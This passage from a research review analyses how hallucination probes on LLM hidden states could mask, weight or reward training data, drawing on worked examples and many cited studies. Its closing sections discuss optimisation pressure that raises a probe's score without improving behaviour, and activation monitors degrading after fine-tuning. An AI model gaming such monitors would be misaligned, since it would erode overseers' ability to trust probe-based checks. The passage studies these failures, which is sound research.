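|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
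| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Han and colleagues present this as small models checking larger ones. That's clearly true where Llama models wrote the claims, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini. The probes did noticeably worse on GPT-4o-mini's claims than on the Llama models' claims, and the smallest checking model did only moderately better than chance.

In the 405B column, probes on the 8B and 70B models ranked the 405B model's claims at least as well as a probe on the 405B model itself. The differences are about as large as the margins of error, so the smaller models' probes may not be better, but they evidently didn't need access to the 405B model's hidden states.

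A reader's hidden states depend only on the text it receives. One example in the paper is the false claim that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the probe gave a 48% chance of being true. The writer might have been guessing, or might have had a strong but mistaken association between Vovin and the academy. The sentence is the same either way, so the reader would give it the same score. If the writer had some internal sign that it was making the claim up, the reader could detect that sign only if it had affected the wording.

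A successful reader must therefore be using its own knowledge of the subject or clues in the text, such as how specific a claim is. Larger readers did better in both studies, which suggests that knowledge matters, since a small model should also be able to notice many of the clues. Neither source is the writer's self-knowledge, but the writer may still have some, because the same error can be detectable in both its hidden states and its text.

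When a model reads its own answer after the original prompt, its hidden states are the same as when it wrote the answer, because they depend only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Obeso and colleagues' scores for models reading their own text could therefore reflect information that another model lacks. Since switching to another model typically lowered the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, that information probably helps little in detecting invented details. This estimate is rough, because the models also differ in the facts they have learned and the LoRA adapters change the hidden states that the probe uses.

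## How a loss mask built from a probe changes what is learned

A probe that scores every token can also decide which tokens a model learns from. Ordinary training averages a loss over all the tokens of a text. A masked loss leaves some of them out:

L = Σ m_t · (−log p(x_t | earlier tokens)) / Σ m_t

Here p(x_t | earlier tokens) is the probability the model assigns to token x_t given the tokens before it. The mask value m_t is 1 when the probe's confabulation score for that token is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A high score means the token probably belongs to an invented claim.

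Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average is 1.15. If the probe flags the last token, the mask drops it and the loss becomes (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. Training now raises the first three probabilities and has no direct effect on the fourth. Because the mask only stops training from making the flagged token more likely, and doesn't make it less likely, it can't by itself teach a model to avoid a false claim or admit ignorance.

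### Two uses for the mask

One use of such a mask is to exclude errors when training on text that a model wrote. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to check their own answers. Each training text contains a first answer, a question that tests it, the model's reply, a second answer to the original question, and a verdict on whether the two answers agree. The team drops wrong answers from the loss and keeps the rest. Their mask relies on reference answers and two judge models, which a probe could replace on text that nobody has graded.

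The mask's other use is on human-written text, where it drops true facts that the model doesn't yet know. A model trained to state such facts may learn to assert things it doesn't know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

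Their further experiments suggest a different cause. Facts about made-up places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget real places, but even a million facts about random identifiers had little effect. The damage therefore seems to come from new facts interfering with similar stored ones, and a probe that detects whether the model knows a fact measures only part of that risk. Dropping facts also means the model never learns them. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of that trade-off by penalising the model when its outputs moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

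A loss mask needs a different signal for model-written text than for accurate human-written text. In model-written text, the probe has to detect that "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, however strongly the model associates Obama with Chicago. Accurate human-written text contains no false claims, so a perfect truth probe would drop nothing from the loss, and a probe for whether the model can recall the fact is closer to what is needed. The best place to read the probe is after "Chicago" when testing whether the claim is false, but before the birthplace when testing whether the model already knew it.

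### What a recall probe leaves in the data

Cheang and colleagues reported counts for Llama 3 8B that show what could happen in the first use. Of 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors (like "Chicago") and 7,381 were unassociated errors (like "Portland"). So 71% of the answers were wrong, and 16% of the wrong answers were associated errors.

Assume that a mask drops 90% of unassociated errors, 30% of associated errors and 10% of correct answers. These rates are invented, but the 30% is realistic for a probe with an AUROC of 0.69, the best that Cheang and colleagues measured on associated errors. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, such a probe catches about 28% of these errors when it wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. Counting each answer as one unit, the mask keeps:

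- 3,506 × 0.9 = 3,155 correct answers
- 1,406 × 0.7 = 984 associated errors
- 7,381 × 0.1 = 738 unassociated errors

That makes 4,877 answers, of which 984 + 738 = 1,722 are wrong. The error rate falls from 71% to 1,722 / 4,877 = 35%, but associated errors make up 984 / 1,722 = 57% of the remaining errors. Their share of the training data also rises, from 11% to 20%. A group's share grows whenever the mask keeps a larger fraction of that group than of the data as a whole, and here it keeps 70% of associated errors but 40% of all answers.

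The result depends heavily on how many associated errors the mask catches. The other two rates stay the same in this table:

| Associated errors dropped | Error rate among kept answers | Associated share of errors | Associated share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 63% | 25% |
| 30% | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| 60% | 29% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 22% | 16% | 3% |

The mask would have to drop about 64% of associated errors just to hold them at 11% of the data.

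Confident errors are likely to do more damage to a different model trained on the text than to the one that wrote them. The loss pushes a token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A model that already gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1, while a model that gives it 20% gets a push of 0.8.

A common way of judging a mask would miss this change in the mix of errors. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, treat the mask as a set of keep-or-drop labels, some of them wrong, and derive an upper bound on the trained model's error. Masking improves the bound when

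noise before − noise after ≥ √(2 ln(4/δ)) · √(1/M) · (√(1/r) − 1)

where noise is the share of wrong labels, M is the number of tokens, r is the share kept, and δ sets the confidence level. If each answer counts as one token and δ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.016. Without a mask, the noise is 71%, because every error is wrongly kept. With the mask, it is 17%, from 1,722 errors kept and 351 correct answers dropped. The bound makes this mask look like a clear success. But it counts all wrong labels equally, so it doesn't register that the remaining errors are mostly ones that repeat a strong association.

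### A mask that filters topics

A probe that detects only how difficult a topic is gives every answer on that topic the same score, so its mask keeps or drops whole topics. Cheang and colleagues' results for people grouped by popularity show how successful such a mask can look. Llama was right about 5% of the time on the least popular people and 52% on the most popular. In a dataset with equal numbers of answers from these two groups, about 72% of the answers would be wrong.

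A mask built from a probe that detects only obscurity would drop the first group and keep the second. The error rate among the kept answers would fall to 48%, and the mask would remove only 9% of the correct answers (5 of every 57). The probe would have an AUROC of 0.79 even though it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

The same mask would largely fail to serve its purpose on human-written text. If a correct answer means the model knows the fact, the mask would drop the few obscure facts the model knows and keep all the popular ones, including the 48% the model doesn't know.

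The recall mask from the worked example also partly filters by topic. If its error rates are the same for popular and obscure people, it keeps 60% of the answers about popular people and 15% of those about obscure ones, so popular people go from half of the data to 80%. Some of that shift is desirable, since most answers about obscure people are wrong. But the model then gets little training on obscure people, and the habit of answering confidently that it learns from popular ones may carry over to them.

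### Masked tokens stay in the context

Setting m_t to 0 removes that token's term from the loss, but the token is still among the earlier tokens in every later term. For example, suppose the model wrote "Obama was born in Chicago and grew up near Lake Michigan." If the mask drops only "Chicago", the model isn't trained to make the false claim, but it still learns to build on it by writing "grew up near Lake Michigan" after the false claim.

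Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separate these two effects by writing the loss with two copies of the text:

L = Σ −log p(y_i | c_1, …, c_(i−1))

In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict each token and also reads it as context for later tokens. A loss mask removes a token as a prediction target but leaves it in the context. In one experiment, researchers replaced about 10% of the training tokens with wrong but plausible words. Masking the loss at exactly those positions repaired none of the damage, while marking the same words as unreliable in the input repaired about 40% of it. A language model chose each replacement to fit the words before it but not the words after it. A false claim in model-written text usually fits both, so these results may not apply to such claims.

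Altinisik and colleagues want the model to see its wrong first answer because it has to learn how to respond to one. Their masks therefore drop tokens from the loss but leave the context unchanged. The narrow mask drops only the wrong answers, and a broader one they also tried drops everything up to and including the last wrong answer. If the first and second answers are both wrong, the broader mask also drops the test question between them.

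*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) deals with part of the problem by giving each sentence the highest of its own risk score and the scores of the sentences it directly relies on. If the first sentence has a risk of 0.8 and the second builds on it, the second gets at least 0.8. The formula applies this only one step back, so a third sentence that relies only on the second is compared with the second's original score, not its raised one.

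### How much each remaining token counts

Dividing by Σ m_t, the number of kept tokens, gives each kept token more weight. If a mask keeps 20% of the tokens, each weighs five times as much as it would in an average over all tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides this way so that updates don't shrink when training uses only a small subset.

In the worked example, the loss is divided by the number of kept answers, so each one weighs 12,293 / 4,877 = 2.5 times as much as before. Associated errors therefore have 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.8 times their original total weight. Dividing by the number of all answers would give these errors 0.7 times their original total weight, but would also reduce the total weight of correct answers. The choice of divisor matters less with optimisers like AdamW, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels.

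The factor isn't constant if the trainer computes the average separately for each batch, the group of texts behind one update. Suppose one batch has 1,000 answers about popular people and another has 1,000 about obscure people. The mask keeps 600 in the first and 146 in the second, so each kept answer in the second batch weighs about four times as much as one in the first. Of those 146 answers, 101 are wrong. Errors have 46% of the total weight across the two batches, compared with 31% if both batches shared one denominator.

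Shuffling the data makes batches more alike and reduces this effect. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in a model of speech tokens, where batches differed in size because recordings differed in length. Grouping recordings by length in the first pass slightly improved the model's predictions when the loss was averaged within each batch. The gain disappeared when the loss was divided by a fixed denominator instead.

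Averaging the loss over tokens has its own drawback if the training data include short refusals. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that should write nothing when it hears only noise. The training target for noise is a single token, compared with about forty for a spoken sentence, so it got about 2% of the weight and the model barely learned to do this. Averaging within each example first corrects the imbalance, but if a mask leaves only two tokens of a long answer, those two get the weight of a whole example.

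### Updating the mask or keeping it fixed

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "Chicago" or "Honolulu", and the mask keeps 90% of the "Chicago" answers and 70% of the "Honolulu" ones, perhaps because the probe responds to familiarity. A model that fits the kept answers perfectly will then say "Chicago" with probability

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

If the new model writes fresh answers and the same probe masks them, the preference compounds. After n rounds, the odds of "Chicago" are (0.9 / 0.7)^n, which gives a probability of 0.78 after five rounds. A single mask on a fixed set of answers would stop at 0.56. Compounding helps when the probe favours the right answer, but it also amplifies any consistent bias.

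*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar loop without a probe. A model gets rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so a popular wrong answer becomes more common, which makes it still more likely to win the next vote.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in weights based on token probabilities. When the weights came from the model in training, tokens that started with a high probability moved towards certainty, and the least likely tokens moved towards zero. Weights from a frozen copy of the original model gave better results under every rule they compared. Weights from a frozen copy that had already been fine-tuned on 2,000 examples worked much worse, so freezing alone wasn't enough.

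Pang and colleagues had more success with updating. They score tokens by how much a reference model improves on a base model. Updating the reference during training gave a higher average benchmark score than keeping it fixed for two of three models, but the gains were uneven. Over four rounds with their smallest model, TruthfulQA rose from 45 to 51, while the knowledge test MMLU slipped from 57 to 56.

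A fixed mask avoids the loop but goes out of date. It may still exclude a fact the model has since learned from other text, or treat a fact as known after the model has forgotten it. Applying a frozen probe to the model as it trains creates a different problem, because any movement of the hidden states along w changes the scores. If training raises the total inside the sigmoid by 1, a claim at −0.5 moves to 0.5, so its score rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and a threshold of 0.5 drops it.

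Kaplan and colleagues measured how far hidden states move during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the average cosine between a state before and after training fell to about 0.95 (18 degrees) as the model learned the question format, and to about 0.89 (27 degrees) when it also learned facts about realistic-sounding places. These averages don't show how much of the movement lay along any particular probe's direction.

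### Hard masks and soft weights

The same loss also allows weights between 0 and 1. Given a confabulation score s_t, a natural choice is to replace m_t with 1 − s_t, so that tokens with high scores count less instead of being left out. Miscalibrated scores affect this weighting differently from a mask of 0s and 1s.

A hard mask depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold. An earlier probe gave 70 right answers a correctness score of 0.9 and 30 wrong ones 0.8, so a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 removes every error. Using the same scores as soft weights leaves errors with (30 × 0.8) / (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.8) = 28% of the total weight, barely less than the original 30%. Soft weights work well only when right answers score much higher than wrong ones, and neither good ranking nor good calibration guarantees that. Another earlier probe, which gave every answer 0.7, was perfectly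 calibrated, but weighting by its scores leaves errors at 30%.

If miscalibration multiplies every soft weight by the same factor, dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it. Soft weights also change less than a hard mask when the probe's scores shift slightly. If the confabulation scores for a whole topic drift from 0.45 to 0.55, a hard mask with a threshold of 0.5 goes from keeping the topic to dropping it, while the soft weight falls only from 0.55 to 0.45.

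Xu and colleagues go further and penalise risky tokens. They add a loss term proportional to the risk times −log(1 − p), which pushes the token's probability p down. If a mask wrongly flags a true claim, the model doesn't learn from it, but a penalty on the same claim trains the model against it. To limit the damage, they apply the penalty only if the token would remain the model's first choice after its probability was multiplied by 1 − risk. For a token at 80% with a runner-up at 15%, that means a risk below about 0.46. Overestimating the risk can therefore switch the penalty off, as when the score for a false claim rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

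## Experiments that mask or filter training data

No published experiment seems to have used a self-knowledge or confabulation probe as a token-level loss mask. Obeso and colleagues' probe scores every token and could supply such a mask, but they built it to monitor answers as a model writes them. The method in *CASAL META* trains a model on its own representations of what it knows. It replaces the usual loss with one computed on the hidden states, so it doesn't select tokens either.

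In the closest experiment, An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a self-knowledge probe to choose which questions to train on. Several other teams masked or reweighted single tokens, but chose them by other means. Each experiment can stand in for part of the missing test:

| Study | What selects the text | What training drops or weakens | What it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|
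| An and colleagues | A self-knowledge probe | Whole questions | Whether a probe's confidence picks out better training data |
| Altinisik and colleagues | Answer keys and judge models | Wrong answers | A mask with few labelling errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Factuality annotations | Doubtful factual phrases | The same, in longer answers |
| Yuan and colleagues | Known positions of planted errors | The planted words | The effect of masked errors as context |
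| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | A topic probe on a separate model | Medical tokens | The effect of wrong labels on a filter |
| Wang and colleagues | Output probabilities | Unlikely tokens | The effect of taking scores from the model in training |

### Dropping questions near the probe's boundary

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, teaches a model to say "I don't know". They had Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions, graded the answers, and trained a logistic regression on last-layer hidden states to predict which were right. One version reads the last token of the question and another reads the end of the model's answer. They then ran the probe on the other 77,622 training questions and measured how far each hidden state was from the boundary where the probe's score is 0.5:

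distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, is the same for every question, so ranking questions by distance is the same as ranking them by how far their scores are from 0.5. A question scored 0.95 ranks the same as one scored 0.05.

GeoDe keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the probe's decision boundary. It drops the rest because the probe is unreliable near the boundary, with an AUROC below 0.6 on the nearest tenth of questions. For the questions it keeps, the training target is the reference answer if the probe predicts that the model will be right, and "I don't know" if it predicts an error.

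The team's reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the trained model answers questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. These scores are for the version that reads the question. Training did not use Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| How the team chose targets | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Llama, Natural Questions | Qwen, Natural Questions |
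|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers, no filter | 74.4 | 75.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Probe's predictions, no filter | 75.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Probe's predictions, farthest 25% | 77.1 | 77.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

The best evidence that distance matters comes from training Qwen on other quarters of the data. Qwen scored 77.6 on TriviaQA when trained on the farthest quarter, 74.6 with a middle quarter and 73.2 with the nearest.

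But a control without a probe achieved nearly half of GeoDe's improvement on TriviaQA. The team sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that Qwen got right every time or wrong every time. This raised the score from 75.0 to 76.2, compared with 75.6 for the GeoDe version that reads the end of the answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Using the probe still takes much less compute than sampling ten answers to every question.

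A few other details make the size of the gain uncertain. The 25% cut-off gave the best TriviaQA score of the five that the team tried on Qwen, 77.6, while keeping 50% gave only 75.6. If the team chose the cut-off using these test results, 77.6 somewhat overstates the method's performance. The team found that models give more right answers and more wrong ones when fewer of the training targets are "I don't know". Filtering by distance can change the share of these targets, which could explain part of the difference between the quarters. In the version that reads the end of the answer, all six figures for the middle quarter are identical to those for training without a filter, which looks like a copying error.

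### Confident errors far from the boundary

Distance measures how confident the probe is, not whether it's right. Suppose the model says that Obama was born in Chicago, and the probe gives the question a score of 0.95 because the association between Obama and Chicago is strong. GeoDe keeps this question, treats it as known, and trains the model on the reference answer, "Honolulu". The model doesn't learn to repeat its mistake, but it doesn't learn to abstain either. It learns to answer when its hidden state is similar, so it may confidently give another wrong answer to a new question of the same kind.

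Ordinary refusal training would have used "I don't know" as the target here, because the model's answer was wrong. The ten-sample control would have done the same if the model had said "Chicago" all ten times. GeoDe therefore trains the model to refuse fewer confident errors than either method without a probe, although Cheang and colleagues had little success when they trained Llama to refuse such errors. GeoDe also trains the model to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but the probe's score is 0.05.

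An and colleagues don't report results for confident errors separately, but one of their tests may bear on them. After GeoDe training, Qwen abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities but on only 67.6% of questions with false premises about familiar things. The gap was much smaller for Llama, at 98.2% and 92.4%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts give models an illusion of knowledge. We would also expect this gap if the probe reads recall. All of these questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 100%.

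In one of their tests with supplied passages, the probe indicated higher confidence in a wrong answer. The probe score was 0.605 when Qwen was asked where Latin came from. It fell to 0.456 after a passage that contained the answer, then rose to 0.721 after a distracting one. Qwen answered "River Tiber" instead of the Italic languages.

### Choosing claims by what the model knows

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) filters individual claims for training, comparing selection by external evidence with selection by the model's internal beliefs. When the claims came from reference texts, the internal filter led to more factual output in all five comparisons. The share of correct claims rose from 54.9% to 66.9% for Mistral 7B on biographies, and from 21.4% to 36.9% for Gemma 7B on plots. An and colleagues adapted their unfiltered probe method from this work.

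In a sixth case, Llama 2 7B on biographies, the internal filter classified every claim as unsupported, which left no training data. Llama 2 may have stored very little information about these people, but a badly chosen cut-off would have the same effect.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without a probe. The researchers rewrote training answers to keep only claims that the base model could recall consistently. With Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, this improved factuality more than the other methods they compared, including one that checked the base model's own claims against external evidence. It also improved refusals on questions the models couldn't answer.

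Both results suggest that, when training text comes from outside the model, it helps to check whether the model already knows a claim as well as whether the claim is true. This is encouraging for probes, which seem to be best at detecting recall. But a loss mask leaves the unknown claim in the text, whereas rewriting the answer removes it.

### Masks with few labelling errors

Altinisik and colleagues tested masking with mostly correct labels while training models to answer a question twice and check whether the answers agree. They compared training without a mask to minimal masking, which drops only the wrong answers, and span masking, which drops everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

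These are the percentages of TriviaQA questions that the four smallest models answered right and wrong after training. They abstained on the rest.

| Model | No masking, right / wrong | Minimal masking, right / wrong | Span masking, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 / 13.2 | 54.4 / 17.5 | 55.5 / 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.6 / 11.0 | 50.0 / 13.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 14.9 | 62.3 / 12.4 | 62.4 / 12.7 |
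| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1 / 6.7 | 52.5 / 14.1 | 51.7 / 10.4 |

Most of the reduction in errors came from the training texts rather than the mask. Gemma 2 2B got 40.8% of the questions wrong before training and 13.2% after training without a mask.

Masking increased the number of right answers in all eight models tested and the number of wrong answers in five, so its clearest effect was that models abstained less. Altinisik and colleagues believe that unmasked training reinforces false answers, but if that were the main effect, masking should have reduced the number of wrong answers. Their overall score, an F1 that balances avoiding errors against keeping answers the original model got right, rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points with minimal masking. With span masking, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.5.

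The gains were less consistent when the team tested two Gemma models on three other question sets. Minimal masking matched or beat no masking in five of the six comparisons, mostly by less than a point, while span masking did worse than no masking in four. So dropping more text than necessary can hurt performance even when the labels are good.

A probe makes more labelling errors than an answer key, so masking with a probe would probably have done no better in this set-up. The gains may be small partly because each model trained on its own wrong answers. It was already likely to give those answers, so leaving them in the loss changed it relatively little.

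The experiment also provides almost no evidence about confident errors, such as when a model wrongly answers "Chicago" both times. The team discarded such texts to avoid conflicting lessons, so the experiment tested the mask only on errors that the model later contradicted.

Training a model on another model's texts often failed to teach it when to abstain. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on about 30% of questions after training on its own texts, but on only 0.3% after training on Gemma 2 9B's. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each model family represents uncertainty differently, but this can't fully explain the failures, because Gemma 2 2B also rarely abstained after training on texts from Gemma 2 9B, which is in the same family.

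Xu and colleagues tested a mask on factual phrases in longer answers. Their training data were replies that DeepSeek-V3 had written to real user requests, with annotations of how well supported each fact was. The mask dropped every factual phrase that fell short of the top score. These are average benchmark scores for Qwen3 4B:

| Training | Factual tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.01 | 75.35 |
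| Mask only | 73.84 | 74.99 |
| Penalty on risky tokens only | 74.33 | 72.97 |
| Mask and penalty | 74.49 | 77.06 |

The mask alone didn't help. Its average score on the factual tests differed from that of ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.17 points, which is probably noise. Changing the strength of the penalty moved that average between 73.65 and 74.49 with no clear trend. The tests could also have missed a benefit, because none measured how often the model invents facts when it has to rely on memory. Two of them supplied retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether a reply was faithful to a given text.

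### Leaving the masked words in view

Yuan and colleagues' experiment with plausible but wrong words is a stricter test of masking because they inserted the errors themselves and used the errors' exact positions to set the mask. They measured the damage as the increase in the trained model's prediction loss on clean text.

GPT-2 large did slightly worse with the mask than without it (a recovery of −13% of the damage), and SmolLM2 was almost unchanged (−0.3%). GPT-2 may have done worse because the mask removed about a tenth of the training targets.

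For the reliability flag, the team kept every token in the loss but added a learned vector to the input at each position, one vector for reliable tokens and another for planted ones. The flag undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. It improved GPT-2's predictions on 97% of passages in the clean test text, compared with 17% for the mask.

The difference fits another of their experiments, which planted words only as prediction targets or only as context. Plausible words did more damage as context, and random words did more damage as targets. A mask acts only on the target, so it may help more against obvious garbage than against fluent errors.

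A confabulation probe could supply labels for flagging as easily as for masking. But the 40% may not carry over to invented claims, which usually fit the text after them as well as the text before. When Yuan and colleagues planted words that fitted the text on both sides, the more predictable ones did slightly less damage as context. Prediction loss on clean text also doesn't measure whether a model has learned to make false claims.

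*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows the same problem in an attempt to keep models from learning medicine. It compares masking medical tokens with removal, which also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them. The researchers then fine-tuned their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered model. Compared with models that had been made to forget medicine by a standard method after training, the models trained with masking needed about 3 times as many tokens to catch up and those trained with removal needed 13 times as many, which makes removal about four times as robust as masking.

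Removal also made it easier to teach the models to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, they refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model, while masked models refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Both results suggest that a model learns something about masked words by reading them. However, removing words can leave a false claim implied by the remaining text, since hiding "Chicago" would still leave a sentence about Obama growing up near Lake Michigan.

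### How much labelling error a filter can tolerate

The filter in *Shaping capabilities* was a linear probe on a separate 224-million-parameter model that read each token and the text on both sides of it. The probe learned to recognise medical tokens from labels derived from the internal features of Gemma 2 9B. It disagreed with those labels on 11% of tokens, but the labels were noisy, so its true error rate could be higher or lower.

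Even so, it filtered very effectively. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with removal. Dropping whole documents was less effective, since the unfiltered model then needed about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects.

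To see how much accuracy mattered, the researchers flipped labels at random. If the probe is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, then

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a label ends up right if the probe was right and it didn't flip, or the probe was wrong and it did. With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less.

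The researchers found that a poor classifier could still filter well if its threshold was lowered. The classifier then catches nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Labels for whole sentences or documents were also nearly as useful for training the probe as labels for single tokens. This is encouraging for confabulation probes, because their training labels usually cover whole claims.

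A small separate model can detect whether a sentence is about medicine because the topic is visible in the text and is the same for every model. Self-knowledge is harder to detect this way, since the text doesn't show whether a particular model knows a fact, and the answer may change as the model trains. The researchers leave using the trained model's own representations to future work.

Lowering the threshold to catch confident errors would also discard many more correct answers. Cheang and colleagues' best detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on errors like "Chicago" and 0.93 on errors like "Portland". If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the "Portland" errors means dropping about 21% of correct answers, while catching 90% of the "Chicago" errors means dropping about 72%. Random flips don't reproduce this problem because they affect every kind of text equally, whereas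 a probe that reads recall would keep making the same kind of mistake.

### Scores from the model in training

Wang and colleagues' PriFT method weights tokens using output probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model, not probes. DFT, an existing method, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model being trained currently gives it. PriFT's first version applies the same rule with the original model's probabilities.

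The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and measured pass@16, the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| Weights from the model in training | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| Weights from the original model | 39.65 | 68.62 |

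Switching the source of the weights raised Pass@16 by 14.76 points. With weights from the model in training, a typical attempt was more accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. This fits the self-reinforcement the team saw in the token probabilities.

Self-reinforcement probably doesn't explain all 14.76 points, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such weights and also reduced Pass@16 to 55.52. Weights from the original model seem to prevent some of the damage that fine-tuning does even without self-reinforcement. On Qwen3 8B, the same switch raised Pass@16 by only 6.36 points, and the result was still below the original model's.

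The team tried taking the weights from a running average of the model in training. This generally worked better the more slowly the average changed, but it never beat taking them from the fixed original model.

PriFT's second version is a binary mask, which either keeps a token or drops it. It keeps a token if the original model assigns a combined probability of at least 0.5 to that token and all others that are no more likely. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mask keeps the second because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and drops the third. This version reached a Pass@16 of 69.60.

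The equivalent for a probe would be to score all the training text once with the original model and store the mask. That would prevent training from changing the scores, but it wouldn't correct the original model's confident errors. If the original model gives the wrong answer "Chicago" a probability of 90%, both versions of PriFT give it nearly full weight, or more weight than a correct answer the model finds less likely.

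## Probes as rewards and penalties during training

A mask selects from existing text, so answers that the probe overrates appear in training only as often as they appear in the data. A reward instead scores what the model writes during training, so if the probe overrates some kind of answer, the model learns to write more of it, even if it was rare at the start.

### From scores to updates

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a reward. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage:

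advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a probe scores four attempts 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely. A mask with a cut-off of 0.45 would train the model equally on the first three attempts and ignore the fourth.

Subtracting the average cancels whatever the attempts have in common. A probe that detects only how hard the question is gives every attempt the same score, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. A useful reward must distinguish better attempts from worse ones at the same task, and correctness probes can be weak at this. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a linear probe on Qwen3 14B had an AUROC of only 0.650 when it compared answers to the same question. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest worked about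 as well as a majority vote.

A probe can also supply a penalty, which the trainer adds to the ordinary loss:

L = L_text + λ · p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's score for some unwanted behaviour, computed from the hidden states h of the model being trained, and λ sets how much the score counts. For a linear probe, the gradient of p(h) with respect to h is p(1 − p)w, so every update pushes the hidden states directly against w. A reward can instead be just a number attached to a finished text, without this direct push on the hidden states.

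A probe used in training can fail through drift or optimisation pressure. In drift, training changes the hidden states for reasons unrelated to the probe, which makes the probe less accurate. Under optimisation pressure, training improves the probe's score without improving the behaviour. Both can lower the probe's AUROC, so to tell them apart a researcher needs a comparison model trained on the same data without the probe's score. Any drop in AUROC in that model must come from drift.

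### Drift under ordinary training

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in ordinary ways, and tested the probes again to measure drift. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. No update used a probe's score.

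| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model with LoRA adapters | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent test results. The results combine six layers and five versions of each probe, but each model went through only four distinct fine-tuning runs, not counting versions with the adapters merged into the weights, which behaved almost identically. Still, the contrast between fine-tuning and quantization is too large to be explained by how the results were counted.

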